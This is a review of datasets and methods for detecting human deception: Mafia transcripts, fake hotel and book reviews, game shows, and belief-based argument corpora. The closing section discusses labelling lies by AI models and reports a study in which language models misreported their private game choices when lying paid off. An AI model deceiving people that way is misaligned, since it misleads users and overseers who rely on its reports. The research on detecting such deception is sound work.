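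Yoo and Kim gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same kind of task, with instructions but no training examples. They cut 15 of the games off at the end of different days to make 31 partial transcripts, and asked GPT-4 to name the two mafia members in each. BERT, in the table below, is an older language model they trained on 23 other games.

| Predictor | Named at least one | Named both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6% | 19.4% |
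| BERT, judging each player in turn | 56.1% | 10.3% |
| BERT, judging all players together | 45.2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.9% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 33.0% | 1.7% |

The random baseline is too low because it drew from twelve names, although the games averaged fewer than ten players. In a ten-player game, two names picked at random include at least one of the two mafia members 38% of the time. GPT-3.5 therefore performed close to chance. GPT-4 did clearly better, but on few games.

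Yoo and Kim also compared GPT-4 with the human players. When it had to name one living player, GPT-4 was right 45% of the time, while about 31% of the bystanders' votes went to a mafia member. The paper's text gives the human figure as 28.8%. A bystander who votes at random on the first day of a ten-player game has a 25% chance of being right, so the human players were not much better than chance. GPT-4 had some advantages over them, since it could reread the whole conversation and nobody was trying to win its vote.

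But GPT-4 relied on voting records as well as language. When Yoo and Kim removed the voting records, the share of transcripts in which it named at least one mafia member fell from 80.6% to 64.5%. When they gave it only the voting records, the share was 22.6%. Votes are good evidence in Mafia, but a conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent.

The rules of the game alone can reveal much about players' roles. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lists every possible assignment of roles and discards those that contradict what the game has revealed, such as the innocence of each night's victim. When the program used nothing the players said, its best assignment was right for 90% of players in Ibraheem's games, including those whose roles were already public. When it also used the players' stated suspicions, accuracy fell to 76%, below the 79% achieved by calling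 everyone a bystander.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to do the same task, did poorly in the same study. It gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.56 when it read the whole chat and 0.66 when it read only the current day's. Guessing from the known share of mafia would score 0.68. This doesn't contradict Yoo and Kim's result, because they used a larger model and scored only the two players it named as most suspicious. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

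### One lie in five statements

Suppose Ana is in the mafia, Ben and Cleo are innocent, and Dan died in the night. During the discussion, Ana makes four true statements and one false one, and Ben makes an honest mistake.

| Speaker and statement | True? | A lie? | Meant to mislead? | Role label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: Dan died last night | Yes | No | No | Deceptive |
| Ana: two mafia members are left | Yes | No | No | Deceptive |
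| Ana: Cleo has hardly spoken today | Yes | No | Probably | Deceptive |
| Ana: Ben voted against Dan yesterday | Yes | No | Probably | Deceptive |
| Ana: I'm a bystander | No | Yes | Yes | Deceptive |
| Ben: Cleo is in the mafia | No | No | No | Truthful |

A detector that reproduced the role labels perfectly would flag all five of Ana's statements, although only one is a lie, so its precision as a lie detector would be 20%. Its precision would be higher under the broader definition of deception, because Ana's remarks about Cleo and Ben are true but seem chosen to direct suspicion at innocent people. Two of her five statements are harmless even under that definition. The role label classifies Ben correctly, but a fact-checker would not.

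Ibraheem and colleagues knew about this problem, but argue that falsehoods and lies are properties of statements, while deceptive intent is a property of the speaker, and a deceiver may say many true things. This gives little reason to label each message, but it does support labeling a whole player, which would suit someone who wanted to know whether an AI system was pursuing a hidden goal.

The alternative is to label each statement by what its speaker knew. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 2,360 utterances from the Lai recordings. The researchers first recorded by hand who had done what during the game's night phase. A language model then marked an utterance true if it followed from the speaker's private knowledge, false if that knowledge contradicted it, and neutral otherwise. People checked the labels for a fifth of one part of the data and agreed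 with 96.6% of them.

Under this scheme, Ana's claim to be a bystander is false, her other statements are true, and Ben's accusation is neutral because he is guessing. The scheme misses Ana's insinuations, but it no longer treats her report of Dan's death as deceptive. Most of the real utterances were neutral, including over 90% of questions, so labeling every utterance by role would mark many of the deceivers' questions and idle remarks as deception. The twelve models that Kang and colleagues tested detected false statements poorly. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 42 out of 100 for false statements by experienced players and 30 for false statements by novices.

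A detector trained on role labels needs a feature that separates Ana from Ben, and the lie itself may not help, since Ben will also say that he is a bystander. One possible feature is how often a player names or accuses others. In five of the games that Ibraheem and colleagues examined by hand, mafia members referred to other players 2.00 times each on average, and bystanders 1.06 times. In one test game, the GPT-2 model gave a 98% probability of being mafia to a bystander who kept naming and accusing others, as honest players also do when they hunt for the mafia.

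Some of that difference may arise because the mafia tend to live longer and so have more chances to speak. They choose the night's victims and rarely have reason to choose themselves. For a similar reason, 69 of the 72 players who never said anything in Ibraheem's games were bystanders. The researchers left silent players out of their scores, but a detector could still learn that people who say little are honest.

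Innocent players also sometimes claim a false role for tactical reasons, and labeling by role marks these lies as truthful. Xu and colleagues found only a handful of games in which this happened, so few labels here are wrong for this reason. Such lies would matter more in versions with many special roles, where a valuable player may want to avoid attention. A detector trained on those games would learn to classify the lies as truthful.

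### What the game leaves out

Everyone who plays Mafia has agreed to be lied to, so players have little reason to feel guilty about lying. This may be why the mafia on Mafiascum used no more negative emotion words than other players. De Ruiter and Kachergis give other reasons why the effects might be small, such as the slow pace of the forum and the players' long practice at deceiving.

The stakes are low as well. Ibraheem and colleagues paid players $2.50 for finishing, plus an hourly rate for time spent waiting, and mention no bonus for winning. Staging high-stakes deception may be unethical, as noted in the paper on the Chinese Werewolf database. Kang and colleagues warn that their labels depend on the rules of a closed game and do not carry over to deception outside it. They advise against using detectors trained on these labels in interrogations or hiring.

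Players also know there are deceivers among them, which changes how honest people write. De Ruiter and Kachergis compare two earlier studies that reached opposite results. In one, students tried to persuade a partner by email, and the deceivers, who had been told the solution they were arguing for was wrong, wrote more than the honest students. In the other, which covered 1,192 games on a Chinese Mafia site, the deceivers wrote less. One explanation is that the honest Mafia players were trying to find the liars, while the honest students did not know that anyone might be deceiving them.

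The programs were usually given the number of mafia members too. Ibraheem and colleagues told theirs how many to name, and Yoo and Kim asked for exactly two. Someone checking a chatbot's answers doesn't know how many, if any, are deceptive.

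## Deceptive reviews written by people

Unlike a liar in Diplomacy or Mafia, someone who writes a fake review lies once, to strangers who can't question them, usually about an experience that never took place. Reviews make up a good part of the available data on human deception. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 datasets, five of which are collections of reviews. The best known of these covers hotels in Chicago, and classifiers identify its fakes with about 90% accuracy. This accuracy is far higher than any result on the game transcripts, but it is less clear how much of it comes from recognising deception.

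### Invented stays at real hotels

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to write a fake review of one of the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on TripAdvisor. Each worker saw the hotel's name and website and was asked to imagine working in its marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, positive review that seemed to come from a customer. Workers spent eight minutes on average and wrote about 116 words. Each worker could submit only one review, so a classifier could not succeed by learning one person's habits.

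The truthful half came from TripAdvisor. Ott and colleagues started with 6,977 reviews of the same hotels and kept only five-star reviews in English. They dropped very short reviews and those by first-time reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be fake. From the remaining 2,124, they picked 400 similar in length to the fakes. They could not confirm that the reviewers were honest or had even stayed at the hotels, but they expected popular hotels to attract relatively few fakes.

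Two years later, *Negative Deceptive Opinion Spam* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2013) added negative reviews. Aston University's catalogue entry for the full collection, *Deceptive Opinion Spam Corpus v1.4* (2022), lists 400 fake negative reviews from Mechanical Turk and 400 truthful ones from six travel and review sites, which bring the total to 1,600 reviews.

In the 2011 study, three students judged 160 of the positive reviews, half of them fake, as a human comparison for the classifiers. The researchers had first tried Mechanical Turk workers, but some seemed to be answering at random. The classifiers were support vector machines, which combine weighted features much as Newman's formula does. They judged all 800 positive reviews, and each test used hotels that were not in their training data.

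| Judge or classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three students | 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% |
| Parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) | 73.0% |
| LIWC categories | 76.8% |
| Single words | 88.4% |
| Single words, word pairs and LIWC | 89.8% |

Only the best student did reliably better than chance. Another called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. Classifiers that used psychological categories did much worse than those that used a plain list of words, and adding the categories to words and word pairs raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Later methods have hardly improved on that accuracy. *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) reports 90.5% on the hotel reviews with BERT, slightly below the 91.2% that Feng and colleagues achieved in 2012 with word counts and sentence structure.

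Some of the psychological cues were also reversed. In Newman's formula, "I" is a sign of truth, but here it was among the strongest signs of a fake. Ott and colleagues suggest that the workers referred to themselves to make their reviews more credible. The fakes also contained fewer negative emotion words, which is unsurprising because the instructions asked for praise.

### Why "Chicago" predicts a fake

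"Chicago" topped the 2011 classifier's list of signs of deception. The paper prints two reviews of the James Chicago hotel that show the pattern. The genuine one calls the hotel "The James" and never names the city, while the fake begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary" and mentions Chicago twice more.

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked language models to explain why certain words predict whether a review is fake, and then tested the explanations. They first fitted logistic regressions to the 1,600 reviews and found 30 words that consistently predicted either fake or genuine reviews. They gave the list to four models and asked what patterns of writing might explain it. The answers amounted to nine descriptions. One was that fake reviews use generic terms and prominent place or brand names, which would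 account for "Chicago". Another was that genuine reviews mention specific features of the room.

A language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the tests matter more than the explanations. In one test, the same four models judged the hotel reviews with and without the nine descriptions in their instructions. All four were more accurate with the descriptions, by 2 to 4.5 percentage points, and the best result rose from 66.9% to 69.6%. This is fairly weak support for the explanations, because the researchers had picked the 30 words using the same reviews they tested the models on.

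(Qu and colleagues call the results without descriptions no better than guessing, but accuracy ranged from 55% to 67% on balanced data. Their F1 scores were low because the models missed more than half of the fakes, much like the trusting student.)

A second test used 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. The researchers measured how well a review fitted a description by prompting another language model, Gemma, to write a review of that kind and calculating the probability it gave to the actual text. A classifier trained on Chicago reviews was right on 74.0% of the reviews from the other cities using words alone, 71.7% using the descriptions alone and 77.9% using both, a gain of 19 reviews over words alone. The descriptions therefore improved accuracy outside Chicago as well. In a classifier trained on the three-city reviews, the names of those cities were again among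 the strongest signs of a fake.

### Invention, or the way the data were made

The three-city test shows that name-dropping isn't peculiar to Chicago, but it doesn't show that invention causes it. In both datasets the fakes came from paid workers and the genuine reviews from travellers. The two groups differed in whether they had stayed at the hotel, but also in who they were, why they were writing and what they had in front of them. Most of the telling words have an explanation of each kind:

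| Word and what it predicts | Explanation from invention | Explanation from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" (fake) | With no stay to describe, the writer falls back on the name | The task supplied the hotel's name and website |
| "luxury" (fake) | Liars exaggerate | The instructions for positive fakes asked for praise on behalf of a marketing department |
| "small", "bathroom" (genuine) | Guests remember what the room was like | A hotel's website is unlikely to dwell on a small bathroom |
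| "Priceline" (genuine) | Guests remember how they booked | Some of the truthful complaints came from Priceline |

Seventeen of the 20 hotel names in Aston University's list contain "Chicago", which supports the second explanation for the word. A worker who copied a hotel's full name would usually have typed "Chicago" without choosing to mention the city. "Priceline" is even more suspect, because a classifier that uses it may partly be recognising the website a review came from.

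*Fake opinion detection* (Fornaciari, Cagnina and colleagues, 2020) separates some of these causes in an experiment with book reviews. The researchers collected 776 Amazon reviews that someone had probably paid for. Most were five-star reviews of books by four authors who had admitted buying reviews, and the rest were by Sandra Parker, who had described in the press how she wrote reviews for money. As genuine examples, the researchers took 776 five-star reviews of books by authors such as Stephen King and Rudyard Kipling, who would have no reason to buy praise. They then commissioned 1,552 fake reviews of the same books from online workers, with instructions much like those for the hotel reviews.

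The researchers trained each classifier on the genuine reviews and one of three sets of fakes, then tested it on the bought and genuine Amazon reviews.

| Fakes used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bought reviews from Amazon | 89.6% |
| Commissioned fakes of the books with bought reviews | 75.8% |
| Commissioned fakes of the books with genuine reviews | 50.8% |

In the first two rows, the fake and genuine reviews are about different books in both training and testing, so a classifier can do well by recognising a book's subject. In the third row, the commissioned fakes and the genuine reviews used in training discuss the same books, which removes this shortcut, and accuracy falls to chance. That classifier flagged 37% of the bought reviews and 36% of the genuine ones.

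Another classifier distinguished the bought fake reviews from commissioned fake reviews of the same books with 85.9% accuracy. Both groups were supposed to be deceptive, so it must have relied on something else, such as differences between people who write reviews professionally and people who do small online jobs. This is a serious concern for the hotel dataset, because a classifier could reach a figure similar to the 90% accuracy there by recognising Mechanical Turk workers, though the result doesn't prove that this happened.

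The best remedy is to collect the true and false reviews from the same people. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Boulder Lies and Truth* does this for hotels and electronic products. Each writer wrote a positive and a negative review of the same item, and recorded whether they had used it or knew it. According to Velutharambath and Klinger, the labels distinguish a false opinion of a familiar item from a review of an unfamiliar one, which the writer must invent entirely. The fake reviews in the Chicago dataset are all of the second kind.

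### Finding fakes that someone really posted

Researchers who commission fake reviews know where the fakes came from, but those who collect reviews from real platforms must infer which ones are fake. Each method of inferring this gives the "fake" label a different meaning.

| Method | What counts as a fake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned writing | A worker invented it on request | Paid volunteers may not write like real fraudsters |
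| Confessions | Its author or the product's seller admitted to the trade | Sincere fans may have reviewed the same product |
| Recruitment posts | A suspected paid reviewer praised a product named in a job advert | Software has to guess who the paid reviewers are |
| Platform filters | The website's own software hid it | The filter's rules are secret |
| Suspicious accounts | The reviewer behaved oddly | Honest customers behave oddly too |

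Even a confession leaves some doubt about whether a paid review was deceptive. Parker said that nobody formally asked her to lie, and that reviewers had to turn down a job if they couldn't give five stars, so some of the praise she was paid for may have been sincere.

Yelp's filter is a popular source of labels because it sorts large numbers of reviews for free. A detector trained on its decisions learns to imitate the filter, including its mistakes. Fornaciari and colleagues recount that in 2013 Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on the commissioned hotel fakes, and that these models performed close to chance on Yelp reviews. The failure could mean that commissioned fakes are unrealistic or that Yelp's labels are wrong, which is why the book experiment relied on confessions.

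Fornaciari and colleagues also tried labelling reviews by behaviour. They used three warning signs: another review of the book appeared within two days, the reviewer used a nickname, and Amazon had no record of a purchase. If every review with at least two signs were fake, 67% of their 6,759 reviews would be fake, which they did not believe. The nickname was almost useless as evidence when they checked it against reviews whose status they knew.

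### From books to beauty products

In *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection*, Yao, Dai and colleagues (2017) collected the largest set of real-world fake reviews by tracing them from recruitment posts. They searched three websites where people advertise small paid jobs and found requests for Amazon reviews. They followed the links to the products, then to the products' reviewers, and then to other products those people had reviewed. An algorithm grouped reviewers who had worked on the same jobs or behaved alike. A review counted as deceptive only if its author was in the suspect group and its product had appeared in a job post, and as truthful only if neither the author nor the product was under suspicion. This produced 10,114 deceptive reviews by 1,540 people.

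Yao and colleagues had reviews of books, health and beauty products, electronics, and films, so they could train a detector on one type of product and test it on the others. A quarter of the reviews in their experiments were fake. The scores below are F1 for the fake reviews, out of 100.

| Features | Same type of product | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 83.9 | 41.8 |
| Sentence structure, without the words | 59.5 | 45.1 |
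| LIWC categories | 53.3 | 34.2 |
| Parts of speech | 41.6 | 33.4 |

The score of the detector based on single words fell by half when it was tested on reviews of other products. At this base rate, a program that called every review fake would score 40. The detector was still somewhat useful, since 73% of the reviews it flagged were fake, but it caught only 29% of the fakes.

The shortcut that Fornaciari and colleagues later exposed is probably part of the explanation. The labelling rule puts the deceptive and truthful reviews on different products, so words that identify a heavily promoted book would help classify other reviews of that book but not a review of a phone. Performance dropped less with sentence-structure features, perhaps because they carry little information about the product.

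Yao and colleagues improved the cross-product score to 49.1 by adding features suited to paid promotion, including 299 advertising phrases, measures of sentence complexity, and the number of words a review shared with the product's title. They had noticed that fake reviewers often repeat a product's name, sometimes copying five or more words in a row. This matches the "Chicago" pattern, and because these reviews weren't written for researchers, it is a more credible sign of review fraud. Adding 1,232 fake reviews of various other products to the training data raised the score to 58.2.

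Individual style also affected detection. The researchers picked four prolific fake reviewers, two who wrote short sentences full of advertising words and two who wrote longer, more personal ones. A detector trained on one reviewer reached an F1 of 70 to 80 on another of the same type, but as low as 30 on one of the other type. All four were people doing the same job, so the authorship confound can arise even without machine-written text.

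### One text and no reply

A detector trained on these reviews can learn how people write about an experience they didn't have. They rely on names and stock details, and say less about the layout of the room. This may help detect review fraud, where the writers often have only a product page to work from. It is less clearly useful for detecting deception by a language model, which has no memories of real stays to contrast with invented ones.

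The reviews are not conversations, so a hotel reviewer, unlike a Diplomacy player, never has to answer a doubtful reader or stay consistent with earlier statements. The hotel dataset has one text from each paid writer, so researchers cannot use it to study how a person's language changes as a deception develops, or how that person writes when honest. The dataset also contains no broken promises and no true statements chosen to mislead.

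## Three ways to decide what counts as a lie

The labels on Diplomacy messages, Mafia transcripts and hotel reviews are based on different kinds of evidence. A label can depend on what the sender intended or believed, what the receiver came to believe, or whether someone checked the statement and found it false.

### One statement, eight cases

Suppose a woman selling a used car tells a buyer, "This car has never been in a crash." Three things can vary independently: whether she is trying to mislead him, whether he ends up with a false belief about the car, and whether the statement is false. This gives eight cases.

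| Case | Seller meant to deceive? | Buyer misled? | Statement false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest truth: there was no crash, and he believes her | No | No | No |
| Misunderstanding: there was no crash, but he also concludes that the engine is sound, and neither of them knows it is failing | No | Yes | No |
| Honest mistake: an earlier owner hid a crash from her, and he believes her | No | Yes | Yes |
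| Doubted mistake: an earlier owner hid a crash from her, but he doesn't believe her | No | No | Yes |
| Successful lie: she knows about a crash, and he believes her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed lie: she knows about a crash, but he has seen the repair bill | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misleading truth: there was no crash, but she knows the engine is failing and gets him to think the car is sound | Yes | Yes | No |
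| Accidental truth: she wrongly thinks there was a crash, and he believes her denial | Yes | No | No |

The three standards give the same label only to the honest truth and the successful lie. Fact-checking would count the honest mistake as a lie but not the misleading truth, while judging by the seller's intention would do the reverse. The failed lie counts as a lie under both of those standards, but not if the label depends on whether the seller fooled the buyer.

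A speaker can also believe what she says and still intend to deceive. Comparing the statement of the seller who tells the misleading truth with her beliefs would not reveal the deception, so a researcher has to know what she was trying to achieve.

The receiver's belief is hard to use by itself. In the Diplomacy data, receivers recorded whether each message seemed truthful, so a player who rightly trusted an honest message would give the same label as one who believed a lie. These labels are mainly useful for showing whether a known attempt at deception succeeded.

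### Game shows with the answer on file

Labels based on falsehood don't require a confession, but they do require a reliable record of the facts. Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, found such a record in 1956 to 1959 episodes of the American game show of that name. Three contestants claimed to be the same person. The host read out facts about the real one from a signed affidavit, and four judges questioned the contestants and voted on who was real. The two impostors could lie, but the real contestant had to answer truthfully.

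The researchers transcribed 150 sessions, with 450 contestants and 1,546 utterances, and called the dataset T4TEXT. They replaced the names and randomly swapped the contestants' numbers in case a language model had been trained on the episodes.

Each wrong vote earned the three contestants $250 to share, so the real one also profited when the judges chose an impostor. This encouraged true but misleading answers. In a session about a swimmer, someone asked the real contestant about the boat she had taken to England. She answered that she hadn't gone by boat because she gets seasick, and didn't say how she had got there. All four judges voted for impostors, whose tans and athletic builds helped to mislead them. Her answer passes a fact-check, even though she stood to gain if the judges picked someone else. In another session the real contestant gave a wrong answer by mistake, which a fact-check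 would count against her.

Hazra and Majumder's best method used GPT-4 in two stages. For each question and answer, GPT-4 first judged whether the answer agreed with the affidavit, contradicted it or did neither, and whether the answer was ambiguous, overconfident or a half-truth. GPT-4 then read the conversation with these notes attached and chose which contestant was the real one.

| Judge or model | Picked the real contestant |
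|---|---|
| Judges on the show | 41.3% |
| GPT-4 in two stages | 39.3% |
| BERT, trained on the other sessions | 35.3% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 34.7% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 32.0% |

(A second table in the paper puts the judges at 40.0%.)

Hazra and Majumder conclude that their models can detect deception, but the evidence is weak. The two-stage method was right in 59 of 150 sessions, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 14. The judges' lead over chance is more secure because it is based on 600 votes. Accuracy fell most, by seven points, when the researchers removed the check for half-truths. That fits the real contestants' strategy, but seven points is only about ten sessions. The judges could also see and hear the contestants. In one session they all recognised the real contestant, helped by a Southern accent that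 the transcript doesn't preserve.

In Box of Lies, a game on Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show*, each lie is a false description of an object. A player opens one of nine boxes and describes what is inside, truthfully or not, to an opponent who can see the player's face but not the object. The opponent then guesses whether the description is true. Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2019) built the *Box of Lies* dataset from 25 videos of the game, featuring 26 players, and annotated 1,049 utterances for language, facial expression and behaviour in conversation.

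The player has seen the object, so a false description is unlikely to be an honest mistake, and intention and falsehood coincide closely in this game. The opponent's guess also records what the opponent believed. It is difficult to decide how much speech a label should cover. In an example from Soldner and colleagues, a player describes a red lobster as green. Only the colour is false, but the researchers treat the whole description as a lie.

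The base rate of lies depends on what is counted. Soldner and colleagues count rounds of the game, while Velutharambath and Klinger extracted the statements that had a truth label. *SVC 2026* (2026), which describes a deception-detection competition, gives totals for all 1,049 utterances.

| Unit | Deceptive | Truthful | Share deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of the game | 39 | 29 | 57% |
| Statements with a truth label | 400 | 101 | 80% |
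| All utterances | 862 | 187 | 82% |

These differences make the published accuracy figures hard to interpret. The best classifier in the original study reached 69%. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) reports that it scored 66% with language alone and 61% with nonverbal cues, compared with 55% for people. Hazra and Majumder, however, describe language as the weakest predictor in that study. A later system, presented in *Multimodal deception detection using automatically extracted acoustic, visual, and lexical features*, reached 73% without hand annotation. But *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* also reports that 65% of the answers were deceptive. If the test data had the same share, a program that always answered "deceptive" would score 65%, only four points below the original result. Also, most of the guests are actors, who may lie more smoothly than other people.

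Both shows revolve around a checkable fact, but many statements in ordinary conversation do not. When Kang and colleagues compared Werewolf players' statements with what each speaker knew, they could not classify 88.8% of the accusations and 60.2% of the defences in one part of the data as either true or false. Labels based on falsehood would leave these statements out, even if the speaker meant to mislead.

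### Arguing for something one does not believe

In their DeFaBel datasets, Velutharambath and colleagues labelled an argument deceptive if its author didn't believe the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion was true. The same argument that the Earth is flat is therefore honest if its writer sincerely believes it and deceptive if its writer knows that the Earth is round.

This method needs claims on which people disagree, so that the same claim attracts both sincere and insincere arguments. The researchers took 50 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion, and asked people how far they agreed with each claim on a five-point scale. They then calculated how far opinion leaned one way:

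S = [0.8 × (strongly agree − strongly disagree) + 0.2 × (all who agree − all who disagree)] ÷ number of answers

Suppose 30 of 100 people strongly agree, 20 agree, 10 are neutral, 15 disagree and 25 strongly disagree. S is then (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) ÷ 100, or 0.06. A score near zero means opinion is evenly divided. The researchers kept the 30 claims with the most varied answers.

For the first dataset, 171 people wrote arguments in German for claims the researchers assigned, and afterwards reported what they believed. Of the 1,031 texts, 643 argued for a claim the writer reported not believing.

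But people who argue for a claim may persuade themselves. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and may adjust their attitudes to fit. Someone who doubted that watermelon seeds cause indigestion might come to believe it while defending it. Researchers who gave a questionnaire only at the end would then record the new belief and label the argument sincere.

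For two later datasets, one in German and one in English, the researchers therefore recorded beliefs first. Each participant read five pairs of opposing claims, such as that camels store fat in their humps and that they store water there. Participants chose the claim out of the ten that best matched their convictions, confirmed that they strongly believed it, and gave their reasons. After reading that their texts would appear in a public forum, they wrote one argument for the claim and one for its opposite, in random order. The final datasets contain 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive.

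Each person wrote a sincere and an insincere text on the same subject, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a type of author, as it might with the hotel reviews. Velutharambath and colleagues tested the usual cues, such as pronouns, emotion words and sentence length, along with many other features. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in any of the three datasets, although the test was strict enough to miss very weak cues.

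Some cues were significant in four other English datasets, but the correlations across all the datasets ranged only from about −0.2 to 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation in the labels. Some cues also changed direction between datasets. A LIWC score for "authentic" language correlated with truth in opinion essays but with deception in descriptions of people's plans for the week.

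Classifiers did little better with the full texts. On the two later DeFaBel datasets, both the classifiers trained on the cues and a fine-tuned BERT-type model had macro F1 scores close to 0.50, the level of random guessing. On unseen topics from the first dataset, every model scored below the random baseline. The same methods scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on DecOp, a dataset of opinions on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia.

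Language models given only instructions, or instructions with a few examples, usually judged the DeFaBel texts truthful. Their best scores were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57. Larger models did not do much better than small ones, though the largest tested were GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which current models have long surpassed.

The models' explanations suggest that they often treated accuracy as honesty. The researchers show four arguments about camels that Mistral-7B judged truthful, although two were insincere. One writer believed that humps hold water but argued, correctly, that they hold fat. Mistral-7B explained that this argument was truthful because the information was accurate, even though the researchers had told the model that intention mattered more than accuracy.

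Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that the cues disappear because the task rewards persuasion, and a liar can use the same techniques as a debater. They also attribute the weak cues to labelling by belief, but that can't be the whole explanation, because DecOp also labels essays by whether they match the writer's real view, and classifiers do well on it. The researchers suspect that those classifiers exploit patterns peculiar to DecOp. The subject matter may also weaken the cues, since few people would feel guilty about lying on a topic such as camels' humps. The researchers acknowledge that low personal stakes may have made the cues less noticeable, and the promise of a public forum may not have raised the stakes much.

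### Accounts that are mostly true

A person can defend a conclusion they don't believe with premises they do, so even an argument labelled deceptive in DeFaBel can contain statements its writer believes. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, measured this mixing of truth and lies in personal stories. They asked 1,042 people for a true account of a recent experience, such as a job interview or a car accident, and for a version altered to gain some advantage. Participants then copied out each lie in the altered version and rated how deceptive and how central it was.

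The altered accounts averaged 145 words and contained five lies, which made up 32% of the text. Nearly half of the lies drew on the participant's own experiences, and about a third came from imagination alone. One participant described a collision with a driver who had ignored a stop sign. The altered version, meant to increase an insurance claim, kept the traffic, the stop sign, the dog and the mother in the passenger seat, but added that the mother had badly hurt her leg.

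The label "deceptive" on such an account means only that its author changed part of it to mislead, so any particular sentence may still be true. If researchers applied the label to every sentence as a record of falsehood, they would mislabel about two-thirds of the text. Labeling every sentence deceptive makes more sense as a record of intention, because the true details help make the injury believable.

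Texts labeled "truthful" can also mix truth and lies. Loconte and Kleinberg describe an earlier study by Markowitz in which people wrote about their friends and marked the deceptive parts. They marked 37% of the deceptive texts, but also 29% of the truthful ones. A detector trained on those labels would have to learn to distinguish texts with more lying from texts with slightly less. Loconte and Kleinberg suspect that the study's design caused some of this, and they treat the truthful accounts in their own data as entirely true, although they asked participants to mark lies only in the altered versions.

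Marking lies also misses omissions. Participants who had cheated in an exam had to explain, without admitting it, how they had passed. They could do this by leaving the cheating out, which left them nothing to mark.

The best detector in the study, a fine-tuned Llama model, classified 64% of the accounts correctly, while classifiers based on word counts reached 55% to 58%. The researchers also tested a detector from earlier work, which had been 79% accurate on honest or fabricated opinions, memories and plans. It was only 56% accurate on the new accounts.

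| What the earlier detector recognised | Original data | Partly true accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful texts | 81% | 76% |
| Deceptive texts | 78% | 35% |

Loconte and Kleinberg conclude that partly true lies are harder to detect. They argue that if the detector had merely learned the peculiarities of its training data, it would also have become worse at recognising truthful texts. Their conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the detector flagged 35% of the deceptive accounts and 24% of the truthful ones. It had become less likely to flag any text, which could also happen when a detector is given unfamiliar writing. Their results for the fine-tuned Llama are better evidence. Lies made up 34% of the deceptive text in cases it classified correctly and 29% in those it got wrong. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that texts with more lies are easier to detect.

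### Applying the standards to an AI model

Suppose a chatbot is selling a car. Its files record a crash, but it tells the buyer the car has never been in one. Comparing the statement with the files shows that it is false, but it may not be a lie, since the chatbot may have misread the files or not checked them. We can ask the buyer what he now believes to find out whether he was misled, but an honest error would have misled him too.

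A label based on belief requires evidence of what the model would answer in other circumstances. If the chatbot reports the crash to mechanics however they word the question, and denies it only to buyers, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the denial. If its answers change with the wording, it may have no stable belief for the denial to contradict.

Judging a lie by intent requires evidence of a goal. The evidence could be an instruction to hide the crash, or a plan the model wrote before replying, such as a note that mentioning the crash would lose the sale. Many conversations contain neither, and a written plan may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

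*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the lack of clearly labelled examples is the main obstacle to progress on detectors. To distinguish strategic deception from simpler behaviour, researchers have to make claims about a model's internal beliefs and goals. According to the paper, this is difficult at best, and for current models there may be no single correct answer. Human data avoid part of this problem because a Diplomacy player can report which messages were lies, whereas a model's report may itself be dishonest.

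Researchers can still measure whether a model contradicts itself more often when doing so would help it achieve its goal. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) adopts a definition from research on animal behaviour, where scientists also cannot ask their subjects what they intended. A message counts as deceptive if it contradicts information available to the model and would help the model achieve its assigned goal if the receiver believed it.

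The researchers tested 18 models in simple two-player games. In the main version, the model privately chooses A or B and sends its opponent a message, and then the opponent chooses. In the paper's example, the model earns 20 points and its opponent none if both choose A. The model chooses A but writes, "I've decided to choose B." An opponent who believes this and wants to avoid a match will choose A, which earns the model the 20 points. The researchers can identify the false message by comparing it with the model's recorded choice, without asking the model what it believes.

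Taylor and Bergen then changed the incentives. In one version both players did best by cooperating, in another every reward was zero, and in a third the opponent chose before the message arrived, so a lie could not help. They also tried reminding the model that lying is morally wrong. Each model played each version 144 times and was never told to deceive. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions. The models generally misreported more often when it was useful, and those that scored better on reasoning tests tended to misreport more.

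Ordinary errors should not become more common when lying benefits the model, so the experiment gives evidence of deception in the functional sense, without settling whether models have intentions. But the experiment compares rates, and a detector needs labels for individual messages. Suppose a model misreports its choice in 40% of games when lying benefits it and in 10% when it doesn't. About a quarter of the false messages in the first group could then be ordinary errors, and the comparison doesn't show which ones.

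## How detectors of human lies perform on a different human dataset

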